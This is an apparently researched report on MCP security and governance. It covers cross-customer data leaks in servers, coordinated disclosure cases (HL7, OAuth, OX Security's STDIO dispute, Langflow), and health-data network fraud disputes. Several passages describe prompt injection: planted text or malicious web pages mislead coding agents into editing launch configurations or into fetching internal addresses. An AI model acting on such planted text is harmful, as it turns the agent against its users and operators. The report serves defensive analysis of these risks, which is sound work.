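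Even so, nine out of 11 is enough to show that a listing alone is no evidence of safety. OX Security itself advises users to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's MCP registry. Directories would help more by stating what they checked and for which version. An entry might read: "The publisher controls example.com. Version 1.4 passed 37 of 37 required tests in August. Nobody has tested its security." A company could then approve the server for searching public documentation but not for payroll.

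### A passing server that returns the wrong records

Suppose an accounting company runs an MCP server for its customers. One tool takes an invoice number and returns the invoice. The server verifies that the token is valid, names this server as its destination and includes permission to read invoices. It then returns the invoice without checking which customer owns it.

Customer A's agent could ask for invoice 5012, which belongs to customer B, and receive it. The agent need not be malicious, since the model might simply have copied the wrong number from an email. The server would still do well on most checks:

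| Check | Result | Finds the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests | The messages have the right form | No |
| Negative OAuth tests | The server refuses missing, expired and misdirected tokens | No |
| Name check at the MCP Registry | The company controls its domain | No |
| Code of conduct | The company promises not to share data, and means it | No |
| Security test with one account | The server returns that customer's own invoices | Only if the tester tries another customer's invoice number |
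| Security test with two accounts | Customer A's token retrieves customer B's invoice | Yes |

The conformance tests miss the fault because MCP does not define who owns an invoice. The reply to customer A is a valid MCP message, and only the company's own database shows that it went to the wrong customer.

To run the last test, the developer creates two customer accounts and puts a distinctive phrase in each one's records. The developer then uses each account to request the other's records through every tool, and neither phrase should appear in the other account's results. A server with 20 tools that return customer data needs at least 40 requests, one in each direction per tool. The developer can automate these and repeat them after every update. The test must cover searches, exports and lists as well as single records, since a search for "unpaid" could return every customer's unpaid invoices.

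The developer should also have the two accounts make identical requests one after the other, to detect caching faults. MCP's July 2026 version lets a server mark some results as safe to share between users. The conformance suite checks that the mark has a permitted value, but it can't determine whether that value is right for the data. If customer A's data is wrongly marked as safe to share, a cache may pass it to customer B even though the server checks ownership correctly.

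An independent assessor could run the same tests if the company supplied two accounts, and a code review might find the missing comparison without any accounts. The conformance suite could also help, and it would need no accounting-specific logic. A developer would give it two test logins and the number of one record belonging to each. The suite would then use each login to request the other's record and check that the server refuses both requests. The server tests that pcarleton proposed already complete one login, so most of the work would be adding the second.

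## Handling vulnerability reports

Suppose a developer at customer A discovers the fault in the accounting server before the company does, when customer B's name appears on invoice 5012. A public post would show anyone with an account how to get other companies' invoices, and an email to the sales address might go unread. Under coordinated disclosure, the developer reports the flaw privately, and the affected parties fix it before anyone publishes it.

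### From private report to confirmed fix

1. The company receives the report through a private address or form that it published in advance. Someone whose job includes reading such reports replies within a few days.
2. It decides whether the fault lies in a standard, in code that many products share, or in one product.
3. It finds out who else has the fault, and whose data may already have leaked.
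4. It agrees a publication date with the finder and with everyone who has to prepare a fix. A later date lets more of them finish, but it also gives attackers longer to find the flaw themselves.
5. It publishes a notice with the affected versions, the fixed version and anything operators must do besides upgrading.
6. It confirms that the fix works and that operators have installed it. The finder can often help by repeating the original test.

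The accounting company can do most of this alone, because the fault is in its own code. Other faults involve more people, including the standard's steward, the body that maintains it:

| Where the fault lies | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | The steward, then everyone who implements the standard | OAuth, 2009 |
| Shared code | Its maintainer, then everyone with a copy | HL7's stylesheet, 2014 and 2020 |
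| One product | Its maker, then the people who run it | Langflow, 2026 |
| Unrelated products with the same mistake | Each maker separately | Request forgery in MCP servers, 2026 |

### Sample code in many record systems

In March 2014 Josh Mandel, who co-wrote the C-CDA study described earlier, was exploring his account in a commercial record system when he noticed a weakness in how it displayed patient summaries. The weakness came from a stylesheet, a file of rules for turning a document into a web page. HL7 had supplied the stylesheet as an example, and many vendors had copied it with small changes.

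Mandel worked with the project that developed SMART on FHIR. SMART Health IT's *Security vulnerabilities in C-CDA Display using CDA.xsl* explains that the stylesheet accepted any address for an embedded document and copied table attributes that the standard forbids, so a malicious summary could run code in a clinician's browser. The stylesheet also loaded images from any server, which could reveal the address of the current page to outsiders. In the product Mandel was using, that address contained a credential equivalent to the clinician's login.

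Mandel emailed a contact at the vendor on a Saturday. The vendor replied on Sunday evening and had a fix by Thursday night, according to SMART Health IT's *Case study*. When Mandel went back to the product, he found a more dangerous flaw in another viewer, which didn't use HL7's stylesheet but also let documents insert code. That viewer opened message attachments, so a malicious document could have sent itself to everyone in a clinician's address book. The vendor fixed this flaw by the following Thursday.

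Warning the other vendors was much harder. Mandel contacted John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security group, and learned that HL7 had no private way to reach vendors. Mandel also didn't know who had copied the file. He wrote to the makers of web-based record systems in the United States, because he thought those systems were the most likely to have the flaw. He tried the "security@" address at each vendor's domain, along with any sales or general address he could find. None of these addresses worked for ten vendors, so he used their web forms, one of which rejected his warning as advertising.

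The results that SMART Health IT published give these rates:

| Result | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to security addresses that bounced | 55 ÷ 83 | 66% |
| Vendors that replied through any channel | 7 ÷ 83 | 8.4% |
| Vendors that told Mandel whether their product was vulnerable | 3 ÷ 83 | 3.6% |

Of those three vendors, one had a vulnerable product and was already fixing it, and two said theirs were safe. Two other vendors asked for a week to review the report, another explained that it was reselling a different company's product, and another only confirmed receipt. Mandel found no official channel for security reports on any of the 83 websites, though he thought he might have missed some.

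Mandel received seven replies in all, so at least 21 of the 28 messages to security addresses that didn't bounce, or 75%, got no answer. Vendors that didn't reply may still have fixed their products, but Mandel had no way to find out, so he couldn't know how many systems were still vulnerable when he published in early April. The vendor he reached through a contact needed only five days for its first fix, which suggests that finding the right person was a bigger obstacle than writing the fix.

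Grahame Grieve, FHIR's creator, quickly checked whether FHIR had the same weaknesses as the older CDA standard. FHIR already banned active content, but its reference software didn't reject it. Health Intersections' *CDA Security Issues and implications for FHIR* (2014) lists the harmless elements that the schema, two reference implementations and Grieve's own server would accept from then on. Outside images were harder to deal with, because a record's author could use one to learn each time somebody opened the record. Grieve didn't think FHIR could ban them, so he advised developers to start by loading none.

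### HL7's second stylesheet flaw

Another security flaw surfaced in HL7's stylesheet on 16 September 2020. HL7 planned its response at a meeting that month, and the corrected version is dated 21 September. *Errata Packages* (Nelson, 2020) describes how HL7 then searched every published guide based on the same document format and found the vulnerable file in seven. HL7 replaced the file in all seven with a link to a single online repository, where it now maintains the corrected version.

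This was a clear improvement on 2014. HL7 knew which of its publications contained the file, and developers who follow the link will get the current version. However, HL7 asked developers to stop using old copies in a notice dated 10 December, 85 days after the flaw surfaced and 80 days after the fix. Some vendors may have heard sooner, since HL7 labelled at least one corrected guide October 2020.

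The notice also couldn't fix copies of the file already built into products. HL7 could count the guides it had corrected, but not the record systems still running the old file. A steward could partly address this with little effort by keeping a voluntary list of companies that use its sample code, with a security contact for each.

### A flaw in OAuth itself

The OAuth flaw of April 2009 was in the standard, so even a perfect implementation had it. OAuth 1.0 did not ensure that the same person started a connection in an app, approved it at the service that held the data, and returned to the app. In an attack called session fixation, an attacker could start a connection, persuade someone else to approve it, and gain access to that person's data.

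Companies that ran OAuth services coordinated privately before the public advisory of 23 April, and Twitter suspended its OAuth support. Each service could reduce its own risk by suspending support, but a lasting fix required changing the messages between services and apps. The revised standard, OAuth 1.0a, was ready on 24 June, 62 days after the advisory. It had the service issue an unguessable code when a user approved a connection, and the app needed that code to complete the connection. The code returned through the browser of the user who gave approval, so an attacker who had only started the connection didn't have it.

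The people handling the OAuth flaw had an easier task than Mandel in one respect, because fairly few large services ran OAuth and each could switch it off centrally. A flaw in MCP's rules would now affect thousands of servers, many of them run by people the project's maintainers don't know. Standards can also take much longer to correct. The OAuth audience flaw disclosed in January 2025 still had only draft corrections a year and a half later.

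### Whether running a configured command is a flaw

People disagree about whether MCP's STDIO transport has a flaw, whereas everyone agreed that there was one in the HL7 and OAuth cases. A client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. MCP's official libraries pass the command to the operating system without checking that it will start an MCP server. If it doesn't, the client reports an error, but only after the command has run.

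On a person's own laptop this adds little danger, because the person could run the same command anyway. It becomes dangerous when someone else can write the configuration. OX Security found web platforms where customers, or in some cases anyone on the internet, could enter a launch command that ran on the platform's machine. It also found that planted text could mislead some coding assistants into changing the configuration file. The company ran commands on six live platforms, sent more than 30 private reports, and argued that one change to MCP's libraries would have protected all the products built on them.

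OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its findings in April. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic's answer that the reported behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. The makers of two other libraries, LangChain and FastMCP, responded similarly. Cursor pointed out that its users must accept a change to the configuration, and Google called the behaviour of its command-line assistant a known issue with no fix planned soon. After OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to its security policy that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution, but it did not change the code.

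OX estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes his own security gateway, gives 73 million downloads for MCP's Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These total 152 million, which is probably how OX reached its figure. The sum may count some installations more than once, since FastMCP builds on the Python library. A download also doesn't show that a stranger can edit the settings. OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet, 3.7% of the 200,000.

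OX proposed four changes. Each has a different weakness:

| Proposal | What it could prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run only servers named in a fixed manifest | A stranger adding a new command | Users can't add a server until someone edits the manifest |
| Permit only certain commands | Use of plainly unsuitable programs | Some permitted programs can start any other program |
| Require a "dangerous mode" setting for commands supplied while the program runs | A developer exposing the feature without realising the risk | A developer can turn it on and still not check the input |
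| Require marketplaces to list only signed manifests from verified developers | Harmful listings from unknown publishers | It doesn't protect a settings page that strangers can reach |

*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) makes the best case for the maintainers. Hirschberg, a co-founder of the security company ARMO, accepts that the downstream products had real bugs. But he points out that Git, npm, Jupyter and VS Code also run commands from files on a developer's machine, and nobody calls this a critical flaw in them. In his view, the flaw lies wherever untrusted input reaches the file. He also notes that Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server, while some common tools run such commands without asking.

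Smimite makes the same distinction in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. Nearly all the products OX lists are programs that launch servers, and Smimite argues that the official Python library leaves it to them to check what they launch. A server that never starts another program can't have this flaw.

However, it is unclear who can realistically do the checking. In TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, OX's research lead Moshe Siman Tov Bustan says a library could block arbitrary commands until the developer sets a clearly named option, which would give thousands of developers a warning they don't get now. OX also found five earlier vulnerabilities of the same kind, which other researchers had reported separately in 2025 and 2026. The US National Security Agency (NSA) criticizes MCP more broadly, saying that it spread faster than its security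 model developed and that its flexible design leaves room for doubt about safe use.

Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, is relevant to both positions. Its developers had seen the risk and permitted only certain commands, but OX got past the restriction because the developers hadn't adequately checked the arguments passed to those commands. OX takes this as evidence that developers can't be left to write their own filters. But a similar filter in MCP's libraries might well fail in the same way. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* presents this as the maintainers' strongest technical objection, saying that filtering would either break the transport or move the problem one layer down.

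That objection is convincing against a list of permitted commands, but it doesn't apply to the opt-in setting, which filters nothing. Desktop assistants would have to turn the setting on, since their purpose is to run programs the user chooses. A web platform's developer would have to decide whether customers should be able to start programs on the company's machine, and a reviewer could search the code for the setting. MCP could introduce the setting as a warning first, so that existing software kept working.

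Hirschberg concedes that agents weaken his comparison. The older tools relied on a person to read a configuration file before anything ran, but an agent that has read a malicious web page can now edit the file itself. He suggests following direnv, which pins approved files much as a client can pin tool descriptions. Clients could pin launch commands in the same way.

### What the downstream products changed

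Of the ten products in OX's April announcement, it listed three as patched, one as having added a warning and six only as "reported". The advisory shows how different the missing checks were:

| Product | Missing check | Status according to OX |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Which commands a logged-in user may run | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| DocsGPT | Whether the server enforces the limits its settings page implies | Fixed on the official website; latest downloadable version still affected |
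| Upsonic | Arguments given to permitted commands | Warning added |
| Windsurf | The user's approval before a changed configuration takes effect | All versions affected |

LiteLLM (2026) made four changes, one of which limits launch commands to seven familiar programs. Some of these can run almost any code, so the list can't be the only protection. Restricting who may use the feature matters just as much. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) describes a related flaw in LiteLLM's preview of new MCP servers, which accepted a launch command from anyone with a valid key without checking their role. The same version fixed this flaw, which attackers have exploited, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM*.

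OX Security withheld the names of three products but, after three months of private contact, published details of others that had no fix. This let operators take the unpatched products offline or restrict access to them, but it also showed attackers which products to target. A notice is most useful to operators when it names a safe version. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists all versions of the product Bisheng as affected, while OX's announcement marks it as patched, so an operator who read both would not know which version to install.

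### What MCP's security policy covers

Under the Model Context Protocol policy, finders report flaws through GitHub's private advisory system, which the project has turned on for the specification and every official library. Finders therefore don't have to guess an address, as they did with HL7 in 2014. The maintainers who receive a report must check whether other official libraries have the same fault. If they do, the maintainers coordinate so that fixes and advisories can come out together. If the fault is in the specification, they take it to the specification's maintainers. GitHub assigns the public vulnerability number.

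The policy makes sense because the libraries often implement a feature in the same way, and an advisory for one could show attackers what to try on the others. But the deadline for fixing a serious vulnerability depends on the library's tier, and Tier 3 libraries have no deadline. If the same flaw affects libraries in all three tiers, the maintainers may have to choose between holding back a finished fix and publishing while some users are still exposed.

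The policy covers login bypasses, leaked tokens, data exposed to the wrong customer and similar faults caused by the specification or an official library. It also refers finders to a list of intended behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities. One is that a local client and server can attack each other over STDIO. A malicious local server is already running code on the user's machine, so the libraries aren't designed to protect the client from it. A report that one side can crash the other belongs in the ordinary bug tracker, unless the same code is reachable over a remote connection or the attack escapes a sandbox.

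A list like this saves maintainers the time of debating the same design decision with everyone who reports it. Its weakness is that behaviour intended in a library can still cause vulnerabilities in many products, as in OX's reports. Under the policy, a library that runs the command it receives would probably count as working correctly, and the product that let a stranger supply the command is out of scope.

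The project's Security Interest Group is a place to discuss such patterns. It maintains a shared threat model and reviews security guidance, and its remit includes how clients can verify the programs they start. According to the official Model Context Protocol site, the group also helps people who have reported a vulnerability privately but can't reach the right maintainer. It doesn't write instructions for securing individual products.

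MCP's reference servers are example code, as was HL7's stylesheet, which vendors put into products used with real patients. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the servers describes them as educational examples that aren't ready for production, and says the repository is "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". The project could accept private reports about the examples and mark or remove those with known flaws, without promising to fix every one. Otherwise developers may keep copying a flaw after someone has noticed it.

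### The same mistake in five separate servers

In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a request forgery flaw in an MCP server. A server with this flaw doesn't check where an address supplied by an agent leads before fetching it. Whoever steers the agent can then make the server contact systems inside the organisation's own network.

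Google's server did not limit redirects or the network addresses it would contact, a flaw rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which an attacker points a domain name at a new address after the server has checked it. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, but only one checked the address against a list of approved sites. JPMorgan had copied the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the flaw appeared after the copying. Weaviate now restricts the relevant settings to Google's own addresses.

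All five reports came from one independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin. In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that if the problem was structural, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five repairs fit that prediction, but estimating how common the flaw is would also require knowing how many servers Mohiuddin examined and found free of it. Request forgery is also an old problem in ordinary web software, so MCP may not be the cause. Agents probably make it more serious, because text from a stranger can influence the address a model supplies.

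MCP's policy covers almost none of this. No official library was at fault, so nobody had a duty to check which other servers had made the same mistake, and one person had to persuade each organisation in turn. Mohiuddin says five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

Mohiuddin has also proposed general guidance. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, collects flaws that recur in MCP servers. The MCP specification's authorization rules contain many binding security requirements, although the draft says the specification defines none. Those rules don't cover what a tool does with an address after login. The official libraries could help by including a fetch function that refuses internal addresses by default. Developers who used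 it would get the check without having to know about the flaw, and when someone found a way around the check, MCP's existing policy would apply.

### Langflow's incomplete repair

Langflow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, shows why a finder should test again after a fix. It automatically gave visitors an administrator's session. This is convenient on a developer's own computer but dangerous on the public internet, where OX Security found more than 915 copies. According to OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the company reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, who first acknowledged it directly on 18 March, 66 days later.

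*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) recounts an IBM bulletin of 28 October that described the flaws remaining in Langflow after earlier fixes. Those fixes had shortened the life of the automatic session, but Langflow still issued one to anybody who asked. With that session, a stranger could use Langflow's MCP tools to create a workflow containing code, which Langflow would run. IBM rated both the login flaw and the code flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

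The earlier repair changed how long a session lasted but didn't check whether the visitor should have one. A simple test, connecting to the repaired version without an account, would have shown whether it still granted a session. The new way to run code didn't depend on a STDIO launch command, so OX's proposed changes to MCP's libraries would not have prevented it either.

Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, 284 days after OX's first report, turns automatic login off by default in official packages. Operators who relied on automatic login may lock themselves out if they upgrade without first setting up passwords, so some will probably put off upgrading. By early November nobody had publicly confirmed an attack that used the new flaws, though criminals had used an earlier Langflow flaw in ransomware campaigns.

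MCP's policy doesn't cover Langflow's login, and it would be unreasonable to expect MCP's maintainers to test every product that uses the protocol. IBM is the one that can tell its users, and operators have to check their own installations. After upgrading, an operator should confirm that automatic login is off, since a new default may not override a setting someone chose earlier.

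## Choosing who runs the standard

Running a standard involves several separate powers, and the steward usually holds only some of them. MCP's maintainers, for example, can fix an official library, but they can't make IBM fix Langflow or stop operators from running old versions.

### Five powers

Someone decides what the standard says, and someone responds to security reports about it. The owner of the standard's name can object when a company puts it on an incompatible product, and a certifier tells buyers which products passed its tests. Someone also admits and expels participants, a power that matters most when a participant lies.

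| Power | HL7 | IETF | OpenID Foundation | MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the text | Work groups draft, members vote | Working groups draft, a steering group approves | Working groups draft, members vote | MCP's maintainers |
| Owning the name | HL7 | A trust | The foundation | The Linux Foundation |
| Certifying products | In the US, mainly a government programme | Nobody | The foundation, from developers' own test results | Nobody, though the project ranks its official libraries |
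| Admitting and expelling | HL7's members only | No formal membership | The foundation's members only | The foundation's members only |
| Answering security reports | HL7, for its own publications | The relevant working group | The relevant working group | Maintainers, for the specification and official libraries |

None of these bodies controls who uses its standard. If HL7 expelled a company, the company would lose its vote, but its app could still read FHIR records from any hospital that accepted it. Only hospitals, record vendors and the networks that connect them can block the app.

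### Votes, money and appeals

| Body | How it settles the text | Who pays | Where an objector can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HL7 | Ballots of its members | Members, event fees and grants | HL7's own bodies, then in some cases the American National Standards Institute |
| IETF | Chairs judge whether the group agrees | The Internet Society, meeting fees and sponsors | The steering group, then the Internet Architecture Board |
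| OpenID Foundation | Members vote on final versions | Members and certification fees | Ultimately the foundation's board |
| MCP | Maintainers decide on written proposals | The Agentic AI Foundation's members, and the maintainers' employers | MCP's lead maintainers |

A voter who rejects an HL7 draft has to give reasons, and the work group has to respond to them. The IETF avoids votes, and its chairs look instead for "rough consensus", which means a draft can go ahead over an objection once the group has properly considered the objection.

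Even under open rules, a large company has more influence than a small clinic because it can pay staff to spend the months it takes to follow a draft. But an objector at HL7 or the IETF can take a complaint to people outside the group that wrote the draft. MCP has no comparable route. In the STDIO dispute, the people responsible for the design also decided that it wasn't a flaw.

### MCP's move to the Agentic AI Foundation

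Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, just over a year after launching it. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation as a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that also hosts open-source software such as Kubernetes. MCP's maintainers told users that "little changes" for the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, new members and new projects, while the maintainers keep control of MCP's technical direction.

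The Agentic AI Foundation's founding announcement (2025) lists eight platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a technical committee with one seat for each of them. The committee sets the requirements for projects applying to join the foundation and reviews their proposals, but it doesn't vote on changes to MCP.

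David Nalley, who chairs the governing board and works for Amazon Web Services, argues that this arrangement is neutral and fast. His best example is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show an interactive panel inside the assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, launched it together on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the foundation began. Nalley says the neutral structure made their collaboration possible. But the two companies had already published a joint proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed, so they could evidently cooperate without it.

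The better argument for the move is that Anthropic can no longer take back MCP's name or close the project on its own. A company that builds on MCP therefore depends less on the plans of one supplier, which may also be a competitor.

Speed comes mostly from keeping decisions with a small group of maintainers. The IETF took about six years to turn the fix for mix-up attacks into a finished standard. MCP adopted the fix within one release, partly because the IETF had already standardized it.

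Membership figures support the view that large vendors dominate. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members, of which eight (5.5%) had seats on the technical committee. The Gold members shared one representative on the governing board, from Shopify. The foundation's seven working groups are open to every member, but their chairs come from the two most senior tiers. The structure that Nalley describes has no seat for the people whose data the agents handle.

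Five of the eight platinum members sell access to AI models, and Cloudflare hosts many remote MCP servers. Rivalry between these companies makes it hard for any one of them to steer the foundation in favor of its own products. They may still share interests, such as leaving the cost of security checks to server developers.

The committee's narrow role partly answers this criticism, and anyone can watch its meetings. Vendors influence MCP more directly through the maintainers they employ. For example, Paul Carleton and David Soria Parra work for Anthropic, and Kurtis Van Gent works for Google. To judge whether MCP is neutral, it is therefore more important to know how many maintainers each company employs than how many committee seats it holds. The project could publish the maintainer numbers with each release and limit how many core maintainers one company may employ.

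### When the law requires a standard

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, called for record systems to give outside software access to patients' data "without special effort". To implement this, the health department's 2020 rules required certified systems to offer a FHIR interface, and vendors had until the end of 2022 to supply one. Hospitals already needed certified systems, so nobody had to persuade them one at a time to adopt FHIR.

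Many insurers in federal programmes must support electronic prior authorization through FHIR from January 2027, so that a doctor's software can request approval before a treatment. Pennic (2026), in *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints*, reports that two federal agencies announced a test programme for this on 12 November 2026. A ten-week test starting that day would end on 21 January 2027, so unless participants had started earlier, they would still be testing when the requirement took effect.

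US rules name the version of the standard that hospitals must run, so HL7's members no longer make that decision alone. HL7 leaves regulation to others. *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* (Vreeman, 2025) calls it a "trusted, neutral convener" that can specify how to make an AI decision traceable, while others decide what to do with the record.

Daniel Vreeman, HL7's chief standards development officer, also expects HL7 to explore how to adapt MCP and Agent2Agent for use with FHIR. If a later US rule required such an adaptation, hospitals could be tied to one version of MCP for years while the project released two new ones a year. Regulators could avoid this by requiring a result rather than a specific version, for example that a server refuse tokens issued for another service.

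### What binds agent developers now

The US government has so far issued only advice on MCP. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, points out that the protocol doesn't require tokens to expire or rotate, and that many implementations keep few or no audit logs. Its recommendations include using a local server for private data, isolating each tool from the rest of the system, logging every call with its arguments and the identities involved, and having organisations scan their own networks for unapproved MCP servers.

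An organisation can do all of this alone, but another recommendation depends on MCP's maintainers. The NSA recommends that sensitive messages carry signatures and expiry times so that recipients can detect altered or repeated ones. Recipients need to know how to check a signature, so client and server developers would need a common format, either in MCP itself or in an official extension.

The NSA publishes such guidance as part of its responsibility for national security systems and the defence industry. It provides this document "as is", without guarantees, though a contract could require a contractor to follow it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which covers industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. NIST doesn't generally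 regulate private companies either. Its guidance binds them only when a law, regulation or contract adopts it.

MCP's requirements aren't law, so its maintainers can't penalize a developer who breaks them, for example by running a server that accepts tokens meant for another service. The law applies whichever protocol a company uses, so a US hospital that exposes records through an agent still answers to medical privacy regulators.

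### Particle Health and Epic

US health record exchange networks have had to deal with participants accused of lying about why they want the data, a problem that open agent protocols have not yet faced.

Particle Health, a startup, fetched patients' records for its customers partly through Carequality, a framework of common rules under which separate US networks answer each other's requests. On 21 March 2024 Epic complained to Carequality that several of Particle's customers had labelled requests as treatment when they weren't treating the patients. It also accused Particle of hiding who was asking. Epic's customers had supplied more than 7 million records through Particle and received 100,000 back.

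Epic had also stopped answering some of the customers' requests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic, Particle Health dispute exposes broader challenges with sharing patient data*. Particle denied hiding anyone's identity and filed its own complaint. It said Epic had cut off customers, including care providers, using undisclosed criteria and without opening a dispute. Particle Health's *Particle Provides an Update on Carequality Network* cited a rule that a participant with a genuine privacy concern must file a dispute within 30 days.

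A panel of three people from other companies in the framework heard both complaints. One party objected to the choice of panel, but Carequality's steering committee approved it. The panel held two hearings and consulted privacy and technical specialists, and either party could appeal to an advisory council afterwards. Carequality issued its final resolution on 3 October 2024, 196 days after Epic's complaint (Carequality, 2024). Carequality could suspend or expel participants or require them to follow a corrective plan, but it could not fine them.

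The panel saw a video in which one customer offered its service as a way to screen people for possible legal claims. During the demonstration, the customer retrieved a prospective client's records, and the panel assumed it had labelled the request as treatment. Particle said this customer had misled it, and ended their contract after watching the video. A request's stated purpose can be false even when the patient has consented. A second customer confirmed that its requests weren't for treatment, but said it was giving patients their own records and had signed permission from each of them.

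Carequality barred both customers for 12 months, along with any successor and any other company with the same owners, which prevents them from simply returning under a new name. But the published resolution omits the customers' names because they hadn't agreed to its release, so other networks can't use it to recognise them.

Both companies say the outcome favours them. Epic quotes a judge who called the corrective plan that Carequality imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*). Particle's chief executive says Carequality found that Particle was right (The Health Care Blog, *Jason Prestinario, Particle Health*). The findings on the two barred customers support Epic's suspicions about them but don't establish that Particle knew what those customers were doing.

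Particle had already sued Epic in New York in September 2024, alleging that Epic had used its size to crush competition in tools for insurers (Particle Health, 2024). A year later the judge dismissed five of the nine claims, including defamation, as Healthcare Dive reported. Three monopoly claims and one of interference with a contract survived, but Particle still has to prove them. The case was still going on in August 2026.

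### The suit against Health Gorilla

In January 2026 Epic took its next complaint to a federal court in California, suing Health Gorilla, which connects companies to record networks, and several of Health Gorilla's clients. A health technology provider and three hospital groups joined the suit. Epic (2026) said Health Gorilla had enabled its clients to obtain and profit from nearly 300,000 patient records.

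TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports the plaintiffs' allegations that clients posed as care providers and marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join lawsuits. The clients allegedly used shell companies, fictitious websites and false provider numbers, and added useless documents to the networks to appear to be treating patients. Those who were caught allegedly set up new companies.

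Health Gorilla (2026) called the allegations unfounded. It says it suspended the connections as soon as it heard of Epic's concerns, and that Epic is using lawsuits to attack competitors. Its motion to dismiss argues that the complaint shows at most that the company should have known about a fraud. The plaintiffs say Health Gorilla has a duty to vet the clients it lets onto the networks.

The evidence about one client, GuardDog Telehealth, conflicts. In March GuardDog admitted in a court filing that its planned care of patients "did not happen" and that it had supplied records to law firms. It also said it believed Health Gorilla knew. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it of any use other than treatment. Days later the two companies issued a joint statement in which GuardDog's co-owner said its services had been for treatment. That is hard to reconcile with the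 filing, but it supports Health Gorilla's claim that GuardDog had told it the services were for treatment.

Epic dropped another defendant, SelfRx, in June. Epic had accused SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 medical records, and SelfRx said it didn't know who took them (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). If SelfRx is right, someone obtained those records in its name, and the networks' own records weren't enough to identify who it was.

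The defendants also say that Epic sued too soon, because Carequality's contract requires members to use its dispute process first. *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (Keeler, 2026) quotes the one exception, which is for a member who expects irreparable harm and seeks an immediate court order. Brendan Keeler, who writes about health data exchange, considers the defendants' argument potent and thinks it could send the case back to the networks. Particle had complained that Epic acted on its own before the network could rule. In both cases, the parties argued over who should decide before anyone had established what happened.

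The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* listed the case as pending in October 2026. The court had granted a permanent injunction against GuardDog, which agreed to a judgment that bars it from the networks and requires it to delete the records. The allegations against Health Gorilla remain unproven.

### How the networks are tightening control

The Sequoia Project also runs the daily operations of TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement), a national exchange network that the US government established. Joining is voluntary, but members must answer certain requests for records for treatment, so a requester can gain by falsely labeling a request as treatment. According to *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing* (Maitland, 2026), TEFCA grew from 10 million exchanged records to more than a billion in under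 a year, and more than 75 health systems have asked for independent vetting and fraud monitoring.

TEFCA divides authority among several bodies. The Sequoia Project (2026) describes a caucus of participants that votes on procedural changes that materially affect them. The Federal Register's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) covers the approval, suspension and removal of whole networks, and the review of those decisions. The health department's technology office hired an outside firm, Alliance Global Tech, to check that participants follow the rules, and it refers possible crimes to other agencies.

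That contract is worth $1.3 million, according to Healthcare Dive, or about a tenth of a cent for each of the billion records. Critics say the firm has little experience in health technology. Supporters reply that an outsider is less likely to favour either side in disputes between Epic and its rivals.

The technology office also planned to check the people behind each participant, called "principals" in ASTP/ONC (2026), before the participant joins and periodically afterwards. This seems the most useful of the new measures, because checking companies alone won't stop dishonest operators if they do return under new company names.

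Participants can't refuse every doubtful request, because US law prohibits information blocking (unreasonably withholding health data), with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A record vendor that doubts a request from a competitor's customer risks a privacy breach if it answers and a penalty if it wrongly refuses, so it needs somebody independent who can quickly decide whether the request is legitimate.

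### Who could exclude a dishonest agent operator

Suppose that customers of the accounting company described earlier connect an agent sold as a tax assistant. The agent's operator copies their invoices and sells them to debt collectors. Every token is valid, since the customers did agree to let the tax assistant read invoices. Several people could act, but each has limited reach:

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
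|---|---|---|
| A customer | Withdraw consent | Find out where the invoices went |
| The accounting company | Block the client and cancel its tokens | Protect users of other servers |
| A directory | Remove a listing | Stop a client that needs no listing |
| MCP's maintainers | Change the specification | Cancel a token or examine the operator's records |
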